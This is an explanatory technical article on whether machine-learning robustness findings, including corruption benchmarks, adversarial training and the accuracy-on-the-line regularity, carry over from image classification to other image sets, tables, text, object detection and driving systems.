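# Whether robustness findings in machine learning transfer between application domains

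## What it means for a robustness finding to transfer

In machine learning, robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when its inputs or surroundings differ from those in training. Researchers have studied it most closely in image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph a single label such as "dog" or "truck". Engineers then apply the results to other systems, such as object detectors, robots, vehicles and language models. For example, a team might train a classifier until fog and noise barely lower its accuracy, and a carmaker might then build a driving system on the part of that network that turns an image into features. The question is whether the car will drive safely in fog.

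A transfer claim is the claim that a robustness finding from one domain also holds in another. For example, a carmaker relies on one if it takes an image classifier that did well on photographs with computer-generated fog, retrains the network for driving, and assumes without checking that the car will crash less often in fog. For that to be true, the network's features have to stay robust after retraining, the computer-generated fog has to resemble fog on a road, and fewer misread images have to mean fewer crashes.

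### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it receives in use. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) classifies these shifts by origin. Some are adversarial, meaning that someone alters the input to mislead the model. Others are unintentional and result from sensor noise, image compression, changes in lighting, weather, or gradual changes in the world since the training data was collected.

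Fog causes a covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between the input and the correct label, P(Y|X), stays the same. A foggy photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, so the classifier's answer should not change.

*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) argues that calling a system "robust" is incomplete without specifying the mechanism that degrades the data and the performance metric that has to hold up against it. The paper is about biomedical models, but the point applies generally. For an image classifier tested in fog, the mechanism is fog and the metric is accuracy. For a car driving in fog, the mechanism is roughly the same, but the metric might be collisions per thousand kilometres. A claim that robustness transfers from the classifier to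 the car therefore involves a change of metric.

### Common corruptions

ImageNet-C is the usual test of how well a classifier handles fog, noise and similar image damage, which researchers call common corruptions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it by applying 15 types of algorithmic damage to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Three types are noise, namely Gaussian noise, which can appear in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause. Four are blurs (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four are weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severity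 levels, giving 75 damaged versions of the image set.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\big]$$

Here f is the classifier, x an image and y its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and c a corruption drawn from the set C. The formula measures how often the classifier labels a random image correctly after a random corruption is applied. Because this is an average over corruptions, a classifier can score well overall and still perform poorly on foggy images.

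Hendrycks and Dietterich simulate fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which generates a new random cloudy texture for each image. The texture takes no account of distance, so it doesn't reproduce the way real fog hides a distant lorry from a driver before a near one.

Networks should also not train on the test's 15 corruption types, which are meant to represent unforeseen damage. This rule has become hard to follow now that models learn from images scraped from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, one such web-scale dataset, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found images with similar damage. They conclude that most of the 15 types no longer count as out-of-distribution for models trained on such data, and they offer six stranger distortions as a replacement, one of which rebuilds the image as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures.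 Whether a test involves a distribution shift depends on the training set as much as on the test, so a high ImageNet-C score may now mean either that the model copes well with unfamiliar images or that these images were familiar to it.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversary studies a model before altering an image to fool it, whereas fog affects an image the same way whichever model processes it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. They found changes too slight for a person to see and called the altered images adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

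The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), defines "small" by setting the largest change the adversary may make. The size of a change is often measured with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, so the adversary may alter every pixel but none by more than ε. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, note that people usually miss perturbations of up to 8, or see them as noise. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, that is about 3% of the range.

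The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed in the worst way that a search can find within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a minimum on the outside and a maximum on the inside:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

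The symbols are:

- θ, the network's parameters (its weights), which training adjusts;
- x and y, an input and its correct label, drawn from the data distribution 𝒟;
- δ, the perturbation added to the input, and ‖δ‖ its size under the chosen norm;
- ε, the perturbation budget;
- L, the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label;
- 𝔼, the average over the data.

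For each image, the inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation δ that makes the loss largest. The outer minimization searches for weights that keep the average loss low on these worst-case images. In practice, training alternates between the two. A method called projected gradient descent changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back within the perturbation budget whenever it falls outside, and repeats. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed image. The repeated pixel updates make adversarial training require much more computation than ordinary training.

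If the loss inside the brackets is low for every image, no perturbation within the budget causes the network to make an error. This guarantee does not extend to larger perturbations. Fog changes pixel values across whole regions of an image by far more than 8 steps out of 255, so a network could meet the guarantee and still fail in fog. Only an experiment can show whether adversarial training also helps against fog.

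Robustness is also hard to measure. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Lechner and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is NP-hard and infeasible for networks of ordinary size. Researchers therefore run particular attacks and count the examples that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack can only lower the count.

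A transfer claim, as used here, is a claim that a finding carries over between domains. Researchers also use "transfer" for attacks that carry over between models. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, found that a perturbation made for one network can fool another network trained on different images. Neither kind of transfer implies the other.

### Comparing drops across tasks

A classifier's accuracy and a detector's score are not in the same units. Detectors have to draw a box around each object as well as name it, and their usual metric, average precision, rewards finding the objects and penalises false alarms. To compare how far each falls under corruption, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, first take the mean performance under corruption (mPC), averaging the task's own metric over all 15 corruptions and all five severities. They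 then divide by performance on clean images. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, subtract that ratio from one, which gives the relative performance drop:

$$\text{relative drop} = 1-\frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose a detector scores 40 on clean images and averages 28 on corrupted ones. The ratio is 28/40, or 0.70, so the relative drop is 30%.

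A smaller relative drop doesn't always mean a better score on corrupted images. Suppose a second detector scores 50 on clean images and 33 on corrupted ones. Its 34% drop makes it look less robust than the first, yet it finds more in fog (33 against 28), which is presumably what a driver cares about. Michaelis and colleagues ask for all three numbers (clean, corrupted and ratio) for much this reason. The score from random guessing also differs between tasks. A classifier with ten equally common classes gets 10% right by guessing, so one that starts at 90% can hardly lose more than 89% of its performance, whereas a detector that guesses boxes at random scores near zero. Equal percentage drops in different tasks are therefore only roughly equivalent.

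### Four kinds of transfer claim

People who say that robustness transfers may mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them can leave the others wide open.

Transfer may mean that a trained model keeps its robustness when somebody reuses it. Engineers rarely train a detector from scratch. They take a backbone (the part of a vision network that turns an image into features), usually one already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tune it (train it further) on the new task. Yamada and Otani ask whether a backbone that was robust on ImageNet gives a robust detector. The answer could depend heavily on the fine-tuning, since an engineer can freeze the backbone and train only the new output layers, or retrain everything and risk overwriting whatever made the backbone robust. Reuse is attractive mostly because it saves computation. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust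 In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes the hope of doing adversarial training once, during pretraining, and getting robustness on later tasks with little extra work. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) describes a narrower version for robots. It takes the weight changes that a defence produced in one policy (the function by which a robot chooses an action from what it observes) and applies them to a policy for a different task, with no adversarial training on the second task.

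A training method can also transfer between domains without the model's weights. Lechner and colleagues applied adversarial training, whose refinements other researchers had mostly tested on still images, to a driving network, a mobile robot and a gesture recogniser. Michaelis and colleagues took a method from classification that repaints training images with the textures of random paintings, and trained detectors on the repainted images. The claim in these cases is that the same method also produces a robust model when applied to new data. This could be true even where reusing weights fails, because robustness doesn't have to survive fine-tuning.

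A finding can also be a regularity, a pattern that shows up across many models. Work on image classification suggests that larger networks lose less accuracy under adversarial training, and that vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) resist attack better than convolutional networks (which slide small filters across it). These regularities transfer to robotics if the same patterns appear in robots. Rankings of models are regularities too. A ranking on ImageNet-C transfers to object detection if detectors built on the higher-ranked models beat those built on the lower-ranked ones. The ranking can stay the same even if every model does far worse in the new domain, so it may help an engineer choose between models without showing that any of them is good enough.

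The last claim is that a score on one test predicts failure in another system. Hendrycks and Dietterich expected gains on ImageNet-C to indicate gains in robustness generally. Michaelis and colleagues claim more specifically that a detector's score on synthetic corruptions approximates its performance in real rain, snow and fog. A carmaker would need a stronger claim, that the score of one component predicts the collisions of a whole vehicle. Checking this requires benchmark scores for a set of models and failure data for the systems that contain those same models.

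The example of the car in fog depends on both reuse and prediction, because the carmaker keeps the trained weights and relies on the fog score to predict performance on the road. If only the method or the ranking transferred, the carmaker would have good advice about what to train next but would not know how well this car will drive in fog.

### How control differs from classification

A classifier gives one answer per image, while a driving policy issues a series of steering commands that together determine the quality of the drive. Control can therefore tolerate errors better than classification, since a good command may correct a bad one a moment later.

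Feedback can make control less forgiving than image classification. A steering command changes where the camera points next, so small errors can compound, whereas the images in ImageNet-C stay the same whatever the classifier answers. Researchers therefore distinguish an open-loop test, on recorded data that the model's outputs cannot affect, from a closed-loop test, in which the model's actions affect its later inputs. Lechner and colleagues trained their driving networks on recordings of a human driver, then let the networks steer in a simulator and counted how often the car left the road.

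Errors also differ in how serious they are. Accuracy gives the same weight to confusing two breeds of terrier as to mistaking a lorry for open sky, and average precision gives no more weight to a missed pedestrian in the car's path than to one far off on the pavement. Xian and colleagues list the robustness of a component separately from the combined robustness of the system around it. Missing a pedestrian is a component-level failure, and whether it leads to a collision, which is a system-level failure, depends on the rest of the system. This may include a tracker that keeps a record of the pedestrian from earlier frames, a radar, a planner and the brakes, any of which can compensate for the detector's mistake or make it worse.

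## From ImageNet to other image sets, text and tables

An image classifier's in-distribution accuracy is its accuracy on new photographs of the same kind as its training data, and its out-of-distribution accuracy is its accuracy on photographs gathered in some other way. One of the most precise regularities in robustness research is that, across many classifiers, the first often comes close to determining the second. If this held everywhere, an engineer could pick the model with the best ordinary test score and skip the harder tests.

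### The accuracy line

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, built by repeating the steps that produced the original. Classifiers scored 11% to 14% lower on it but ranked in nearly the same order. In one version of the new set, none of the thirteen best models moved more than one place in the ranking.

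In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in other kinds of data, using more than 3,000 trained models. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, tested each on fresh images from both, and plotted one score against the other. The models included neural networks and much older methods, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which label an image by finding the most similar training images).

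Accuracy stops at 100%, so on ordinary axes the points can follow a straight line only over a limited range. Miller and colleagues therefore stretch both axes with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, and fit the line there:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})\;\approx\;a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+b$$

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On this scale, the step from 84% to 97.7% is as big as the step from 50% to 84%. The slope a and the intercept b differ for each pair of datasets. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of zero, for example, the line predicts about 76% out of distribution for a model that scores 84% in distribution, and about 92% for one that scores 97.7%.

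The table gives some of the fits that Miller and colleagues report. R² is the share of the variation in transformed out-of-distribution accuracy that the fitted line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
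| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects, for estimating their pose | The same objects in new lighting and textures | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Training for longer, tuning the settings or adding more images of the same kind moved models along the line but not off it. Even models trained on only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images fell on the same line.

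Pretraining on other images had less regular effects. Networks that started from ImageNet weights stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but followed a different line for the wildlife cameras. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet pretraining helps with a camera in an unfamiliar position because the dataset has photos of objects from many viewpoints, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly overhead. If so, the benefit of reusing a pretrained network depends on whether its original training data covered the kind of change that will occur in the new application.

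The relationship's linear shape carries over between datasets, but its slope and intercept don't. Researchers therefore have to test a fair number of models on the new data before they can use the line to predict how another model will perform there.

### Effective robustness

If out-of-distribution accuracy mostly follows from ordinary accuracy, then a better score on shifted images doesn't show that a robustness method worked. The method may just have produced a better classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two by measuring how far a model lies above the line. They call this effective robustness:

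$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β maps standard accuracy to the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Taori and colleagues fit β to 78 ImageNet models trained without any robustness method, on logit axes, which stretch accuracy much as the probit does. If the line predicts 60% for a model and the model scores 64%, its effective robustness is 4 points. A model exactly on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

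The relative performance drop, which divides the loss by clean performance, doesn't make this correction. In the example with a slope of 0.7, both models are on the line, but the weaker one loses about 10% of its accuracy and the stronger one about 6%. The relative drop therefore makes the stronger model look more robust when it is only more accurate.

Like the relative drop, effective robustness can favour a model that gets fewer of the shifted images right. A method could raise it simply by lowering ordinary accuracy faster than shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the plain change in shifted accuracy when a model f becomes f′ through some robustness method:

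$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f)$$

A useful method should score above zero on both.

### Artificial corruptions and natural changes

With these measures, Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to artificial damage predicts robustness to natural changes. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The artificial conditions included 38 corruptions, images repainted in other styles, and adversarial perturbations. The natural conditions used unmodified pictures, including video frames and images from ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

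Many models had high effective robustness to the artificial corruptions but little or none to ImageNetV2. Across the models with robustness methods or extra training data, the correlation between the two kinds of robustness was only 0.24. The correlation between robustness to adversarial attack and effective robustness to ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

These figures compare scores after subtracting the effect of ordinary accuracy. Raw scores on foggy images and new photographs would still tend to rise together, because both rise with ordinary accuracy. Even the standout models scored only about 2 points above the ImageNetV2 line, and such a small spread tends to weaken any correlation. The finding undermines the use of a high corruption score as evidence of general robustness beyond accuracy. Results on artificial fog could still predict results on real fog, which was not among the natural changes.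 In segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image), results on artificial and real corruptions do correlate strongly.

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result with a different method in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, scored them in many ways, and ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the scores. Errors on corrupted and adversarial images fell under the same factor as errors on ordinary images. Performance on natural out-of-distribution data needed its own additional factor.

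Adversarial training had mixed results in the tests by Taori and colleagues. On two sets of video frames, where a classifier should give the same answer for nearly identical frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points for one common architecture, so the ordinary networks still classified more of the difficult frames correctly. Results were better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points there, so a method designed for artificial perturbations improved accuracy on natural data in that case.

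Only training on much more varied data helped across several natural changes, and it didn't help reliably. One network trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the line, while another trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was slightly below it. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

### Whether rankings survive a change of image set

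The ImageNetV2 result left open whether models keep their ranking only on datasets similar to ImageNet. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could at the same scale, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images in each. They excluded ImageNet's classes and took pictures from a web crawl. They assigned labels automatically by matching captions to dictionary definitions, with no human checking, so the labels are noisy. They trained nine well-known architectures on the dataset from scratch, from AlexNet (2012) to recent vision transformers, giving each the same tuning budget.

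The nine models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was far lower, at roughly 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the relative gains were similar, with the best model about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

This is good evidence that progress in architecture design transfers between image sets. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because each model was tested on data from the same source as its training data, with no distribution shift. The nine architectures were also landmarks, and they differed enough in quality that a modest disturbance wouldn't reorder them. Salaudeen and Hardt mention earlier work in which rankings did not replicate cleanly on some smaller and older datasets, although accuracy there still correlated strongly with accuracy on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark scores can establish,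 makes the related point that different metrics put models in mostly the same order on ImageNet, but comparisons finer than rank depend on the metric.

*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared models that were much more alike. All twelve had the same ResNet-50 backbone and learned their features through self-supervised learning, which uses images without labels. A final layer was then trained on each to name ImageNet's classes. Accuracy on the standard test correlated at about 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNetV2 and on ReaL, which consists of the original test images with corrected labels. On three sets that differed more from the original (renditions, sketches, and photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong), the correlation fell to about 0.6.

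The top of the ranking changed, which would matter to someone choosing a model. DINO came first on ImageNet with 75.1%, but seventh on renditions and eighth on sketches. MoCo, third on ImageNet with 74.4%, came first on both renditions and sketches, about 4 points ahead of the next best model.

The value of 0.6 is uncertain, because with twelve models the usual 95% interval around it runs from nearly zero to almost 0.9. The set of misclassified photographs is also a poor test of these models, because its makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 had got wrong, and none of the twelve ResNet-50s scored above 3.3% on it. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the original ResNet-50 do little better than chance on this set, but that scores rise very quickly with accuracy beyond that point, so a single straight line through all the models would fit badly.

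A larger comparison also found in-distribution accuracy to be a weak guide for choosing between similar models. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, evaluated 3,000 vision transformers on eight shifted versions of ImageNet. The models' in-distribution accuracy varied by about 1.4 points on average, while their out-of-distribution accuracy varied by 3.8 points, and by as much as 11.85 points on one shift. Ho and colleagues extracted the models from three large networks with shared weights instead of training each one separately, so the models may resemble each other more than independently trained ones would.

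The results of Ho and colleagues are compatible with the accuracy line. A line can fit well across models between 50% and 90% accuracy and still be useless for choosing among those between 74% and 75%, where small departures from the line are as large as the differences between the models. Engineers usually choose among models with similar accuracy, because they would not consider an old, much less accurate model such as AlexNet for a new car.

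### Where the line breaks

The clearest failure Miller and colleagues found was in medical images. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to identify which ones contain tumour. The new test images come from a hospital absent from the training data, and differ mainly in how the laboratory stained and scanned the tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread.

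Wenzel and colleagues suggest that such cases aren't rare. They assembled 172 pairs of training and test datasets from ten tasks, fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, and plotted in-distribution accuracy against out-of-distribution accuracy for each pair. The points formed a rising line on some pairs and a vertical line on others, where models with equal accuracy in distribution differed widely out of distribution. Some pairs gave a horizontal line near zero, where nothing the models had learned helped on the new data, and some showed no clear pattern. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that general claims in earlier papers held only for a subset of tasks.

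They never saw a trend of out-of-distribution accuracy falling as in-distribution accuracy rose. In-distribution accuracy was also the best single predictor they could compute from the original data alone, so they still recommend maximising it.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, dispute that advice. They took ten pretrained networks for Camelyon17, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten random seeds for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Among versions of the same network, those with higher in-distribution accuracy usually had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in in-distribution accuracy were small, so they also trained versions with a penalty that pushes each copy to rely on different features. These versions covered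 a much wider range of in-distribution accuracy, and as it increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed this because of the models they examined. To demonstrate the effect, they plotted only the models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together. The falling lines disappeared, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Many benchmarks also come with instructions to keep only the version with the best in-distribution accuracy, which discards the models that could reveal a trade-off.

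Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns between performance on familiar and shifted data, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets, but they say it is hard to estimate how common such patterns are. On Camelyon17, methods that build in extra knowledge about the task beat the best scores in their experiments on both measures at once, so the trade-off isn't a fixed property of the data. The much broader evidence of Wenzel and colleagues probably deserves more weight when choosing between architectures. Still, Teney and colleagues' results are a good reason to test on shifted data before deciding when to stop training or which of several versions of one network to keep.

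Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can also turn negative when training labels are noisy and the inputs contain many nuisance features, which have no real bearing on the answer. They prove that linear classifiers must have a large out-of-distribution error under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features. ImageNot's rankings held even though its labels are noisy too, but its models were tested on data from the same source as their training set.

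### Text and tables

In language, results differ between tasks. Miller and colleagues note that re-created test sets for SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, had already produced a line like the one for ImageNetV2. Teney and colleagues reviewed another group's published results and found a positive relationship for question answering but an inverse one on three benchmarks for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Training data for that task is known to contain shortcuts, such as the fact that one sentence usually follows from another when they share many words. A model that learns this shortcut can do well and then fail on a test set built from exceptions. The question-answering tests involved milder shifts, so these results can't separate the effect of the task from that of the size of the shift.

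Tables are records such as census returns, bank accounts or hospital admissions, with one row per person and one column per fact. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual problem in such data is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), rather than the covariate shift that image benchmarks mostly test. A table leaves out much of what determines the answer, and the omitted facts can differ from place to place. Two people with the same age, education and occupation may earn different amounts in California and in Puerto Rico because rents, wages and employers differ in ways no column records. Drawing on earlier tabular benchmarks, Mattioli and colleagues report that gradient-boosted decision trees, still the strongest method for tables, do poorly when this relation changes.

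Their own experiments, which use US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, show a problem with the accuracy line itself. They turned each row into a sentence, used a language model to convert the sentence into a list of numbers, and trained classifiers on those numbers. Some classifiers collapsed, meaning they gave the same answer for everyone.

A collapsed classifier gives everyone the same answer, so its accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right. If 65% of people in one state and 80% in another earn less than the threshold, every classifier that always answers "less" scores 65% in the first state and 80% in the second, and all these classifiers land on a single point in the plot. A line drawn between that point and a cluster of working models can have a high R² even if there is no relationship among the working models. Mattioli and colleagues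 found that collapse did inflate the correlation in this way. They chose their examples to illustrate the failure, so the results don't show how often it happens. The evidence on tables also remains much thinner than the evidence on images.

### Changed inputs and changed relations

The type of distribution shift is a plausible explanation for why images and tables might differ. Under a covariate shift, a model that had perfectly learned the true relation between inputs and labels would remain perfect. If that relation changes, a model that learned the old one better can do worse on the new data.

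Suppose that 30% of people work in occupations for which the right answer flips between two states, and that two models each get 90% of the remaining people right. The first model has learned little about the 30% and gets 60% of them right in the original state, so its overall accuracy there is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60, or 81%. In the new state it gets 40% of that group right and 75% overall. The second model has learned the group well and gets 90% of it right in the original state, so it scores 90% overall. In the new state it gets 10% of the group right and 66% overall, 9 points below the first model.

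This predicts a rising line when only the inputs change, and that the line may not hold when the relation between inputs and labels changes. The re-created test sets, the artificial fog and the satellite images fit the prediction, but Gaussian noise doesn't. Noise and fog both leave each photograph's label unchanged, yet the R² was 0.44 for noise and 0.990 for fog. Sketches keep their labels too, and the correlation for them was about 0.6. The tissue images are also hard to reconcile with the prediction, since a different stain doesn't change whether a tumour is present. Keeping the relation fixed is therefore not enough to produce a line.

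It isn't necessary either, as a simple model in the paper by Miller and colleagues makes clear. Two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, have inputs scattered around the points μ and −μ, with the same standard deviation σ in each of d directions. A linear classifier with weights θ answers according to the sign of θᵀx, and its accuracy is Φ(θᵀμ / σ‖θ‖). The shift multiplies μ by α, adds β times a random direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ. Putting the new values into the formula for accuracy gives:

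$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but it is close to zero because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen independently of it. The classifiers therefore lie on an accuracy line, even though the class centres have moved and so, in general, the probability of each label for a given input has changed.

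In this model, the line depends on the shift affecting all the classifiers alike. An adversary who sees the weights can align Δ with them, which makes the second term large. Noise can also break the line. If the original data varies a lot in some directions and little in others, noise of equal strength in every direction does most harm to classifiers that rely on the directions with little variation. Two classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy can then differ widely in accuracy on the noisy data. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the usual noise with noise that varied in the same directions as the images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

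Teney and colleagues analyze the opposite case, in which the shift affects exactly the features that distinguish the models. Their data has stable features, which determine the target y in the same way everywhere, and spurious features, which equal y plus noise whose strength depends on the environment. A spurious feature predicts y almost perfectly when the noise is weak but is nearly useless when it is strong. They prove that, with a large enough change in the noise, adding another spurious feature to a model lowers its error in distribution and raises it out of distribution. They generally describe their shifts as changes in the inputs, but changing this noise also changes the probability of y for a given input, so the proof concerns a shift in the relation between inputs and target.

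The tissue images may combine the two cases. A pathologist who looks at the cells can rely on the same relation between image and tumour in every hospital. A network may instead have learned to use a colour that happened to accompany tumours in the training hospitals, and the relation between that colour and the label can change completely in other hospitals. This would explain why the models' results vary so widely after an apparently harmless change in staining, but none of these experiments identifies the features that the networks used.

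The size of the shift, and whether it changes the inputs or their relation to the labels, are therefore poor guides on their own. An engineer who wants to use the line has to check that it holds. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) gives a way to check without labels for the new data. It compares how often pairs of models give the same answer in and out of distribution, and uses a linear pattern in that agreement as a sign that accuracy follows a line too. An engineer should look at the predictions first, because models that have collapsed onto the same answer agree on every input.

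## From image classification to object detection and segmentation

The tests in the previous section changed the data but mostly kept the task of giving each input a single label. A driving system also has to locate things, which object detectors and segmentation networks do. Engineers usually build these networks on an ImageNet classifier, so testing them shows directly whether the classifier's robustness carries over to a new task.

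### How a detector reuses a classifier

Detectors output labelled boxes, and semantic segmentation networks output a class for every pixel. Both tasks measure how well a prediction fits by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the prediction A and the correct answer B share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose a pedestrian's correct box contains 100 pixels, and the detector's box covers 80 of them plus 20 pixels of pavement. The intersection over union (IoU) is 80/120, or 0.67. COCO, a widely used detection benchmark with 80 kinds of object, averages the detector's precision over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. This box counts as correct at thresholds below 0.67 and as wrong at higher ones. Segmentation benchmarks usually report the mean IoU (mIoU) over all classes.

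To build either system, engineers replace the classifier's last layer with a new part, called the head. The last layer uses only the backbone's final, coarsest features, but heads for detection and segmentation usually use features at several resolutions, because small objects need finer detail. These heads therefore depend directly on features that the classifier's last layer does not use, and those features could be less robust than the classifier's predictions.

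Engineers can then train the head alone, with the backbone frozen, or fine-tune the full network:

$$\text{frozen:}\quad \min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(h_w(f_{\theta_0}(x)),\,y)\big]$$

$$\text{full:}\quad \min_{w,\,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(h_w(f_{\theta}(x)),\,y)\big],\quad\text{starting from }\theta=\theta_0$$

Here f is the backbone, θ₀ its weights after ImageNet training, h the head and w the head's weights. As before, L is the loss, x an image and y the correct answer.

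Freezing the pretrained backbone keeps whatever robustness its features have. Full fine-tuning usually gives better results on clean images, so engineers prefer it, but its loss is computed only on clean images. Training can therefore replace a robust feature with a fragile one if that lowers the loss.

### Frozen backbones

Yamada and Otani compared four backbones of similar size. One was an ordinary ResNet50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters. Two were ResNet50s whose ImageNet training included altered images. ANT adds noise designed to mislead the network, and DeepAug+ combines two methods of distorting and blending pictures. The last was Swin-T, a small vision transformer with about 28 million parameters and no special robustness training. It produces features at several resolutions, which suits detection and segmentation.

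They froze each backbone, trained a detection head on COCO and a segmentation head on ADE20K (photographs with 150 classes), and applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the validation images. The table gives the relative performance drop in percent for each group of corruptions.

| Task | Backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Standard ResNet50 | 36.09 | 44.00 | 21.17 | 17.59 |
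| Detection | ANT | 21.90 | 39.25 | 17.70 | 16.22 |
| Detection | DeepAug+ | 16.39 | 29.25 | 15.49 | 11.27 |
| Detection | Swin-T | 18.01 | 38.18 | 17.90 | 10.12 |
| Segmentation | Standard ResNet50 | 48.98 | 29.42 | 17.01 | 25.68 |
| Segmentation | ANT | 17.78 | 23.41 | 12.99 | 25.62 |
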